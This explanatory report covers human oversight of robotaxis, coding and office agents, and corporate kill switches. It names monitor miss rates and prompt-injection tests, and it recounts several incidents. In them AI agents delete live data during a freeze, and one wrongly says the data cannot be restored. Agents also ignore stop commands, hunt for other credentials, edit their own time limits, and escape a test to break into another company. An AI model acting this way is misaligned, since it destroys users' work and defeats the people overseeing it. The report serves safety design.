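Early in 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Waymo said its remote staff have a narrow role. The car's software steers, brakes and chooses the path. When it encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to a pool of remote assistants. One of them answers, on average within seconds, and returns to the pool. The requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. The car may reject the suggestion, and it usually resolves the question before anyone replies.

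The assistants therefore can't override the car, because they can offer it a fact or a path but can't impose one. They also don't monitor the cars, so nobody at the centre is watching when the software is wrong but confident and therefore sends no request.

Other companies give remote staff different powers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, lets its remote staff give only advice, while Tesla lets its staff take the controls as a last resort. The table gives the rules as the companies described them to Markey.

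| Company | What remote staff normally do | Whether they can move the vehicle themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's requests and suggest paths | They can prompt a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training |
| Tesla | Advise the car, change its route or nudge it a short distance | Yes, after other measures fail, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, answer requests and suggest paths | No |
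| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes | No |

Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars on 17 February, or about one for every 43. About half of them work in the Philippines. A senior team in the United States handles collisions, towing and contact with the police.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the replies, criticises the overseas centres partly because signals take longer to reach them. By Waymo's figures, a message takes about 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for an American centre. That delay could be dangerous if someone were steering the car remotely. But an assistant takes several seconds to answer a question, so the extra fifth of a second on the round trip matters much less than the wait for a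 free assistant.

Outsiders can't easily judge how long that wait might be, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. The report also casts doubt on the companies' assurance that a car will ignore bad advice. It cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

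### What passengers and emergency workers can do

A robotaxi passenger can ask for help, but the company controls much of what happens next. In a Tesla, the rider talks over an audio link to a remote operator, who may be in another state and can unlock the doors or change the destination. Remote help may not be enough in an emergency. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes an incident in which vandalism of a Waymo left its passenger helpless and in serious danger.

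Firefighters can call Waymo and ask for a remote operator to move a stalled car. But Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told a city hearing on the power cut that crews can't always get through by phone, and that the operator sometimes can't move the car, so the crew has to move it (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

Moving a robotaxi by hand takes a responder away from the emergency. After a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building in Dallas, a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the emergency crews' way (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). The deputy had the most direct control over the car, but had to reach it and know how to switch it to manual driving. Waymo said in December 2025 that it had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its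 cars.

### The afternoon of the power cut

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The times below come from Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Waymo's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), and text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

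| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1:09 p.m. | The outages begin; they peak about two hours later |
| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still serving the city |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts that a Waymo is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends service |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana texts Lurie that all the reported locations are clear |
| Sunday afternoon | Service resumes |

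Waymo took more than four and a half hours to suspend service. Its staff told the hearing that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and The Voice of San Francisco also reports that PG&E had been too optimistic about when power would return. Both reasons were understandable at two in the afternoon, but they weakened as the blackout continued and the number of blocked cars grew.

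Suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets either. Waymo had to tell its cars to pull over and park, then bring them back to its depots in waves. It also seems to have been slow to tell the mayor. Mawakana wrote that her teams had cleared the reported locations before 7 p.m. and had said they would inform him. She apologised for the "disconnect".

### How many cars stopped, and for how long

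Waymo reported in its filing 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. Some accounts, including KQED's, treat each stop as a separate car and report more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo knew of 62 retrievals by its own roadside crews or tow trucks and two by emergency workers.

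Much less is public about how long the cars blocked traffic. The 1,593 counted stops lasted at least two minutes each, which adds up to at least 53 hours, but the true total could be several times that. Waymo initially withheld the number of stops and a timeline from the regulator as trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the hearing in March 2026, it still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked the roads.

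City agencies kept their own records of the effects. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) lists at least three Waymos that directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

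### Why the requests piled up

Three days after the power cut, Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) gave the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car would sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time requests spiked, the assistants fell behind, and cars waited at junctions for answers.

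Some dispute that the assistants were the whole problem. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that the mobile network also failed and that the cars lost contact with the centre. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blamed regulators for requiring one. The long waits on the hotline fit Waymo's account, since the company said the flood of requests delayed those calls too, but they don't rule out lost connections in parts of the city. Settling the matter would require logs showing when each car sent its request and received its answer.

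Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed, according to Fortune (2025). This was an outside expert's judgment, made within days and not based on an investigation. But it fits the main fact in Waymo's account, that each car behaved as designed and the trouble came from hundreds of them doing so at the same time.

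### When every car has the same question

Robotaxis usually need help with unrelated problems, such as a badly parked truck in Phoenix or a fallen branch in Atlanta. These rarely all happen at once, so a small pool of assistants can serve several cities. But a blackout gives every car in the area the same problem at the same time.

The pool can fall behind quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 70 assistants each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. Cars in other cities use 50 of these answers, which leaves 90 for San Francisco. If 400 cars are in the blackout area and each sends a request every two minutes when answered promptly, they would need 200 answers a minute.

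Unlike the alerts at the central desk described earlier, this backlog can't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. With 90 answers a minute shared among 400 cars, each car gets one every 400/90 minutes. Two of those minutes are the usual gap between requests, and the rest is extra waiting:

400/90 − 2 ≈ 2.4 minutes

More than half of the cars would be standing still at any moment. Doubling the number of cars to 800 would nearly triple the extra wait, to almost 7 minutes.

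Waymo could shorten the wait by adding assistants or by having the cars ask less often. In this example, answering 400 cars promptly, along with the 50 requests a minute from other cities, would take at least 125 assistants, nearly 80% more than the 70 on duty. The extra staff would have to be available at short notice and would have little to do on most days. If each car asked only once every ten minutes, the existing 70 would be enough.

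Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often the cars ask for help. It sent the whole fleet an update that alerts cars to regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This moves a decision from the remote centre to the car, at the risk of losing a human check that might have caught a bad crossing. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not said how many of them a remote assistant approved.

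The company also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by urgency. It would not say how many people it had added. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Koopman argues in the same article that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, which could damage roads and phone networks as well as the power supply.

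Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of robotaxis available if they are overloaded. In San Francisco, a rule like this might have led Waymo to stop accepting new trips well before 5:55 p.m., without anyone having to predict when the power would return. The rule would work less well in an earthquake, when all the cars already on the road might need help within a minute.

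### A stopped car in the wrong place

A robotaxi that waits for an answer follows a cautious default, much like Toyota's assembly line. But a car that stops in a junction can block an ambulance, so it needs something closer to a refinery's ordered shutdown, in which it first gets out of traffic and then parks.

The companies have planned for lost connections. Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway if no assistant responds, and Waymo's cars can look for a place to pull over if they lose contact with the centre. But by Waymo's account of the blackout, the answers arrived late and some cars stayed where they were. With a time limit, a car would treat a long delay like a lost connection. For example, after 30 seconds without an answer, it could move to the kerb if the way was clear.

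Remote help may fail once the street is full. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard for a remote assistant who sees one car's request at a time. A police officer at the junction can see which car has to move first, but has no direct way to tell it to go.

### What California's rules let officials demand

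San Francisco could do little about this, because state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for the vehicles, and the CPUC licenses the passenger service. In 2024 the state passed AB 1777, which gave emergency officials new powers over the companies. The DMV adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July.

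An amended version of the California Legislature's *CA AB1777* provided for a dedicated emergency phone line and a two-way voice device in every car, so that an official beside the car can talk to a remote human operator. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds a 30-second limit on response times. It also lets local emergency officials issue a geofencing directive, an electronic order for a company's cars to leave an area and stay out.

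| What officials can demand | What still depends on the company |
|---|---|
| An answer within 30 seconds | Whether the person who answers can get the car to move |
| That a company's cars leave and avoid an area | The company has to send its fleet the instruction within two minutes, and the cars have to find a way out |
| Access to a car's manual override | The company has to provide the access and explain how to use it |

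The 30-second limit would have greatly helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes. The geofencing power is also stronger than what the city had in December, when the mayor was texting street locations to a chief executive. At the March hearing, Waymo would not commit to connecting its software to the city's notices to avoid an area, but four months later it had to act on such orders.

But the two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its fleet, so a car that is boxed in or waiting for a remote assistant may still be there much later. Only the manual override lets someone at the scene move the car without the company's help at that moment, and that person has to leave other work and get behind the wheel. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that a company whose cars violate a geofence risks permit restrictions or suspension.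 That risk gives the company a reason to prepare, but a penalty doesn't move a car that is already blocking an ambulance.

Three days after the rules took effect, Waymo cars were again caught in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. Lurie then asked the state for tighter standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to keep robotaxis out of emergency crews' way (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026). Federal law could also weaken California's rules. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, warns that the voice device is a vehicle design requirement and may intrude on an area that federal regulators control.

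The state can also stop the cars itself. In November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The order applied to all Waymos on all the state's freeways, even far from any roadworks, but not on city streets.

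## Coding and office agents: the user as the one who stops

Someone using a coding agent can refuse its actions one by one, whereas a robotaxi passenger has little control over the car. Coding agents read and change software and run commands on a computer, and office agents do similar work with email, calendars and documents. Their makers usually rely on the user to stop them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance to users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control". That is true only if the user knows what the agent is about to do, has time to react and has a working control.

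### What the user can do, and when

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has most of the common controls. Suppose a developer asks it to fix an online shop's checkout page.

| Control | What the developer sees | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The exact command or file change before it happens, with a choice to allow or refuse it | The developer has to understand each one, perhaps dozens of times a day |
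| Interruption | A running record of the agent's actions, with a way to halt it or type a correction | The latest action may already have taken effect |
| Permission rules | A settings file that lists what the agent may do without asking | The developer has to foresee what the agent will try |
| Automatic review | Usually nothing, unless a second model blocks an action | The second model can miss a harmful action |
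| Undo | Earlier versions of the project's files, ready to restore | It does not cover what the agent did to other systems |

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says it kept developers from starting a large task and walking away. Developers could turn off the prompts for one kind of command or for everything. They could also run Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage it can do. But a sandbox needs new settings for each new tool, and many tasks need a network connection, which breaks the isolation.

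In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the harness handles each action:

1. It allows actions that only read or search files, and any narrow group of actions that the user has approved in advance. It ignores rules so broad that they would let any program run.
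2. It allows changes to files inside the project, because the user can reverse them.
3. It sends everything else to a second model, which gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the second model looks again and reasons step by step.
5. If the action still looks dangerous, the harness blocks it and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user.

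The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to allow an action.

Anthropic tested the review on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. With the second look, the review blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions but missed 17% of the harmful ones. In a session of 500 harmless actions, the second look would reduce mistaken blocks from about 42 to two. The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

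A mistaken block does little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way and nobody has to restart it. The reviewer can therefore block on fairly weak evidence under the rule p > C/(C + H). Misses are harder to fix. In most of those Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what the request meant, so its meaning is specific knowledge in Jensen and Meckling's sense.

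### Approval by habit

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Anthropic gives no sample size for either figure. The figures also don't show whether users read the prompts, because a careful reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Measuring attention requires inserting a request that users should refuse.

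Anthropic tested whether users stop dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding project in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

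The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Having a tester review the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product, and a result like this supports selling agents that run with fewer interruptions. The testers also had no customers or data of their own to lose, so a developer working on a live system might read more carefully. But low stakes can't easily explain why their performance fell during the session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic says elsewhere that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, which gives them plenty of time to develop the habit of clicking "approve".

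Users were much more willing to reject a plan, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presented before starting work. Some of these rejections probably reflected preference rather than concern about danger. But a plan comes once, in ordinary language, when changing course is still easy, whereas a permission prompt may be one of dozens and show only an obscure command.

Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn them off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules let any Python program run, and such a program can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore get less supervision than one that requires it for only a few.

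Data from real sessions are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. People doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, which would make it look worse than it was.

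Anthropic contracted two outside companies to test the review. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted staged attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. It made 720 attempts on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Against an OpenAI model under a similar review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no review, so the models accounted for nearly all of the protection in that test.

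Even Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode beats a careful person. It still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's supervision of agents changes as they gain experience. The figures below cover interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, before auto mode existed. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, for whatever reason.

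| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action through automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise the agent but have changed their method, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also finds it too simple to say that nobody reviews anything.

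Users who interrupt a larger share of turns aren't necessarily paying closer attention, however. An agent that never has to wait for approval may work for longer at a stretch, giving the user more chances to interrupt each turn. Suppose a new user's turns last one minute and an experienced user's last two. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, they step in about equally often, once every 20 and 22 minutes of the agent's work respectively.

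In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing damage was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. The study measures how often people step in, but not whether they do so in time. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis from outside Anthropic, uses turn length and human involvement, which don't measure timeliness either.

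Whether letting the user interrupt an agent improves on having them approve each action depends on what the agent is doing. If it is editing code that the developer can restore, interruptions are probably better, since the developer can think about the direction of the work instead of approving each line. If the agent is about to delete a live database, an interruption a second later is useless, so something has to block the deletion beforehand.

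Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked permission only for these would ask about four times in every 500 actions, few enough for someone to read each request properly. But Claude classified the actions without seeing their full context, and deleting a test database can look exactly like deleting a live one.

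People also supervised difficult work less, with some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Agents made up for part of this by stopping themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Relying on an agent to ask has the same weakness as relying on a robotaxi to request help, because an agent that is wrong but confident won't ask.

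### How a laboratory checks its agents' work

Usage data can't show what a person has to understand to step in. In fieldwork published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh studied this in a computational biology laboratory. The biologists and computer scientists there gave ordinary laboratory tasks to coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to test whether the agents would do them in a way scientists could accept. They ran each agent under fixed conditions and examined its results and logs afterward instead of watching it continuously, so the study provides more evidence about checking work than about halting it.

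Passi and Singh divide oversight into checking afterwards (post-hoc auditing), watching during the run (real-time monitoring), and setting instructions and limits beforehand (steering).

One task shows why checking the result isn't enough. An agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer passed the automatic test. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

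Reading through an agent's steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite another study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 7,230 words of messages to answer a quiz question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them. Asking the agents for a summary is not an adequate substitute, because models' explanations of their own work are often incomplete or wrong.

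Watching during a run adds time pressure. For another task, in which an agent labeled when a fly's leg was on the ground, the lead researcher used a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines rose together, something had already gone wrong. One good graph can be more useful than a full log, but it can't reveal every mistake. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. An agent that carelessly moves data between them may attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph will still look normal.

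Steering requires the user to predict the agent's mistakes. A short instruction left the agent to choose its own method, and in one small trial the agent did slightly worse. A detailed instruction made the run more expensive, and the team worried that it gave away so much of the method that they were no longer testing the agent. Detailed instructions also take work to write, which reduces the benefit of delegating the task.

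This evidence comes from one laboratory with unusually careful users, and none of its agents was deleting anything. But the fruit fly case shows that a faster stop button doesn't help when an agent finishes normally with a plausible answer, because nobody has a reason to stop it. Passi and Singh argue that employers who make users responsible for such agents must also give them time, training and authority, or users will mainly serve to take the blame.

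### Three agents that did damage before anyone stopped them

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using an AI agent from the coding service Replit. By his account on social media, reported in Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent deleted his live production database during a "code and action freeze". The agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval, but the freeze evidently did not remove its access to the database.

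When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had panicked after some queries came back empty. That statement is poor evidence of the cause, for the reason Passi and Singh give about models' explanations. The agent also told him he couldn't restore the data. Vanlightly, a software engineer who writes about such incidents, reports that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got the data back. If he had trusted the agent, he might have lost it for good.

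In 2026, a coding agent wiped the production data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent had found a token, a digital key for the company's account with its hosting provider, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token for routine work on internet domains and didn't know it could also delete stored data. The agent used the token to send Railway a single command, and Railway's system deleted the data without asking for confirmation.

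According to press reports, the deletion took nine seconds, which left no realistic time to react. It also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same storage volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane reached Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, far too late to prevent the deletion. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

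Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms the main points. The agent found a long-lived token on disk, and Railway's programming interface (API) carried out deletions immediately. Customers who deleted the same data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she explained that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation. It lost her instruction to wait in the process, and then began deleting email.

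Yue saw this happening on her phone and asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. By 6:03 she had told it three times to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini it was working on. She told the agent afterwards that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host", as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports. To stop the agent reliably from her phone, Yue needed a control that acted on the harness rather than another message to the model.

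| Case | Did the person nearest have the information? | The time? | The means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No warning before the deletion, and a false statement afterwards that the loss was permanent | No | An instruction that the agent could ignore, but also a rollback that worked |
| PocketOS | No, the company didn't know what the token could do | No | No, only Railway could recover the data |
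| Inbox | Yes, within minutes at most | Yes, enough to save some of the email | Only at the computer itself |

A better stop button would clearly have helped only Yue. The other two users needed a way to prevent or reverse the deletion. Three cases are too few to show how common each problem is, and they became news partly because nobody stopped the agent in time.

### Permissions, delays and backups

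These failures support the view that engineers should focus more on what an agent is able to do than on how fast a person can react. A token that could only manage domains would have protected PocketOS even if nobody was supervising the agent. If Replit's freeze had revoked the agent's permission to change the live database, the agent couldn't have changed it even if it ignored instructions. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that an agent's authority should extend only as far as the evidence shows that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely. They warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

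Narrow permissions must cover everything the agent can reach. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. Limiting the agent's own credentials would not have helped if it had found others in a file. The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from Sakana AI that hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

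Delays give people time to intervene. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through its API would also remain reversible for 48 hours. With that delay, PocketOS would have had 48 hours instead of nine seconds. The delay does little harm when a deletion is correct, since the data only takes up space for two more days. It resembles the two-hour hold on the invoice agent's payments, except that Railway's customers see the data disappear at once and so have a strong reason to complain.

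Backups work even if nobody notices in time to use the delay, as long as they are recent and the agent can't reach them. A nightly backup limits the loss to one day's work, whereas PocketOS's newest backup was three months old. An owner who regularly practices restoring the data also won't have to ask an agent whether it can be restored.

All three measures still leave work for a person. Someone must notice the missing data within 48 hours, and the fruit fly result would have gone unnoticed for much longer. Restoring an old copy may also erase good work people have done since. The agent also must not have a key that can make the deletion final, or the delay will protect only against accidents that take one step.

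Tight permissions also conflict with the reason for using an agent. A developer who wants the agent to handle unexpected problems can't list every command in advance, so the agent keeps asking for approval, and the developer eventually writes a broad rule that allows nearly everything. Automatic review reduces this pressure but can't establish exactly what the user meant. A company can withdraw an agent's access centrally, but someone first has to discover what the agent is doing.

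Coding agents have an advantage because software developers already keep earlier versions of their files and test each change. Zhu and Cai point out that a narrow coding agent with these tools may be easier to check than a more capable model that works through a user's online accounts. An office agent's mistakes often involve other people. At Anthropic, an agent once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it. If the report had gone out, Anthropic could have deleted the page but not any copies other people had made.

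## Company security teams: central kill switches and the July 2026 breakout

When an office agent goes wrong, its user may be asleep or may not notice. A company security team can then stop the agent remotely, along with any others that share the fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff had to stop the company's own agents, which had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face had cut the agents off six days before OpenAI began to stop them.

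### How a central stop takes effect

An agent usually consists of several programs on several machines, so stopping it takes more than one action. Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent directs three sub-agents, and a scheduler restarts it at 2 a.m. to deal with late invoices.

| What the security team does | What this stops | What can keep the work going |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the process, the running program | The harness on that machine | Software that automatically restarts crashed programs |
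| Revokes the credentials | New payments and changes to the accounts | Other keys, or services that still accept the old ones |
| Blocks the network connection | Anything the machine tries to send | The same keys on another machine |
| Cuts the link to the model | New decisions by the agent | A second model provider that the company set up as a backup |
| Halts sub-agents and empties the queue | Work the agent has already handed on | A queue that passes unfinished jobs to another machine |

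Engineers add restart software and queues so that work continues when a machine fails, but these can also keep an agent running after someone deliberately stops it. The team should therefore disable the agent in the restart software, the queue and the scheduler before ending any of its processes.

If money is leaving every minute, it is better to block the network first, because the team then needs to know only which machine the agent is on, not which keys it holds. Blocking the network also leaves the program's memory intact for investigators, but it disconnects every other program on the machine. None of these actions requires the model to do anything, because a stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

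### Okta's kill switch

Okta sells software that controls which people and programs can use a company's systems. A program that passes its checks receives a temporary token to present to other services. For AI agents, Okta also offers what it calls a kill switch. According to Okta's support page, an administrator has to disable three things by hand:

1. The agent record, which is the agent's entry in the company's list of identities.
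2. The linked application, through which the agent connects.
3. The authorization server, which issues the tokens.

Once all three are off, the agent can't get new tokens. If an administrator stops after the first step, the agent may still get them. The third step may also affect other agents, since any that get their tokens from the same server will stop receiving them.

Nothing triggers the switch automatically, even if an agent breaks a policy or behaves strangely. As of June 2026, Okta planned to add automatic triggers but had not released any. It told customers who needed a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the person on duty. The switch therefore helps customers stop an agent, but they still have to detect the fault and decide what to do.

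Disabling all three components does not cancel tokens the agent already holds, which remain valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately. Suppose the invoice agent's tokens last an hour and it is paying duplicate invoices at $100 a minute. If the administrator forgets to revoke the tokens, up to another $6,000 could go out. A single token would have an average of 30 minutes left, but if the agent and its three sub-agents each hold one, issued at unrelated times, the last would expire after an average of 48 minutes.

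Revoking a token may not work everywhere at once. Some services check with the issuing server each time they receive a token. Others check only the token's digital signature and expiry date, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. The company needs to find out which method its bank and accounting system use before an emergency.

Shorter tokens reduce this problem. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire, so that agents don't run forever. Five-minute tokens would limit the loss after the kill switch is used to $500. But if the authorization server failed for ten minutes, every agent in the company would stop. With one-hour tokens, only about one in six would need a new token during that time.

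### Knowing which agent to stop

A kill switch is little use to a security team that can't tell which agent is causing the trouble. Employees can start agents on many platforms, sometimes under their own accounts, where the agent's actions may look like the employee's. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which sells software for tracking agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible" today and compared it to shutting down the internet. He advises companies to control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's.

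Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, another security company, suggests that a company list all its agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent an identity whose access the company can revoke. Sherlock adds that this identity should be separate from the identity of whoever started the agent. These vendors have products or services to sell, but a simple calculation supports the advice about identities.

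With the earlier figures of $5,000 for a fault and $50 for an unnecessary pause, the team should pause a single suspect if the chance of a fault exceeds about 1%. But if the suspect shares an account with 19 other agents, the team has to pause all 20. If there is no fault, that wastes $1,000. If there is one, idling the 19 healthy agents reduces the benefit to $4,050. The threshold becomes

1,000/(1,000 + 4,050) ≈ 20%

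The team would therefore need much stronger evidence before acting, even though the suspected fault is the same.

Responsibility for the kill switch can also be unclear when AI is part of software the customer has bought. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should use it. If the invoice agent came with the manufacturer's accounting software and ran on the vendor's servers, the security team could withdraw the agent's bank key but could not end the process. It would need the vendor to do that, preferably through a contact who can be reached at night.

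### The NCSC's advice and automatic stops

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice followed several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models and that formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC wants companies to run agents in a sandbox that controls what the agents can communicate with, on the same machine and over a network. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC also says a company should always be able to "pull the plug" at once if someone detects or reports an incident.

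Reports matter because the first person to notice a problem may work outside the company. The NCSC therefore advises companies whose agents contact outside systems to make the agents' owner easy to identify. A supplier who receives 400 identical emails from an agent could then call the right company instead of blocking the sender.

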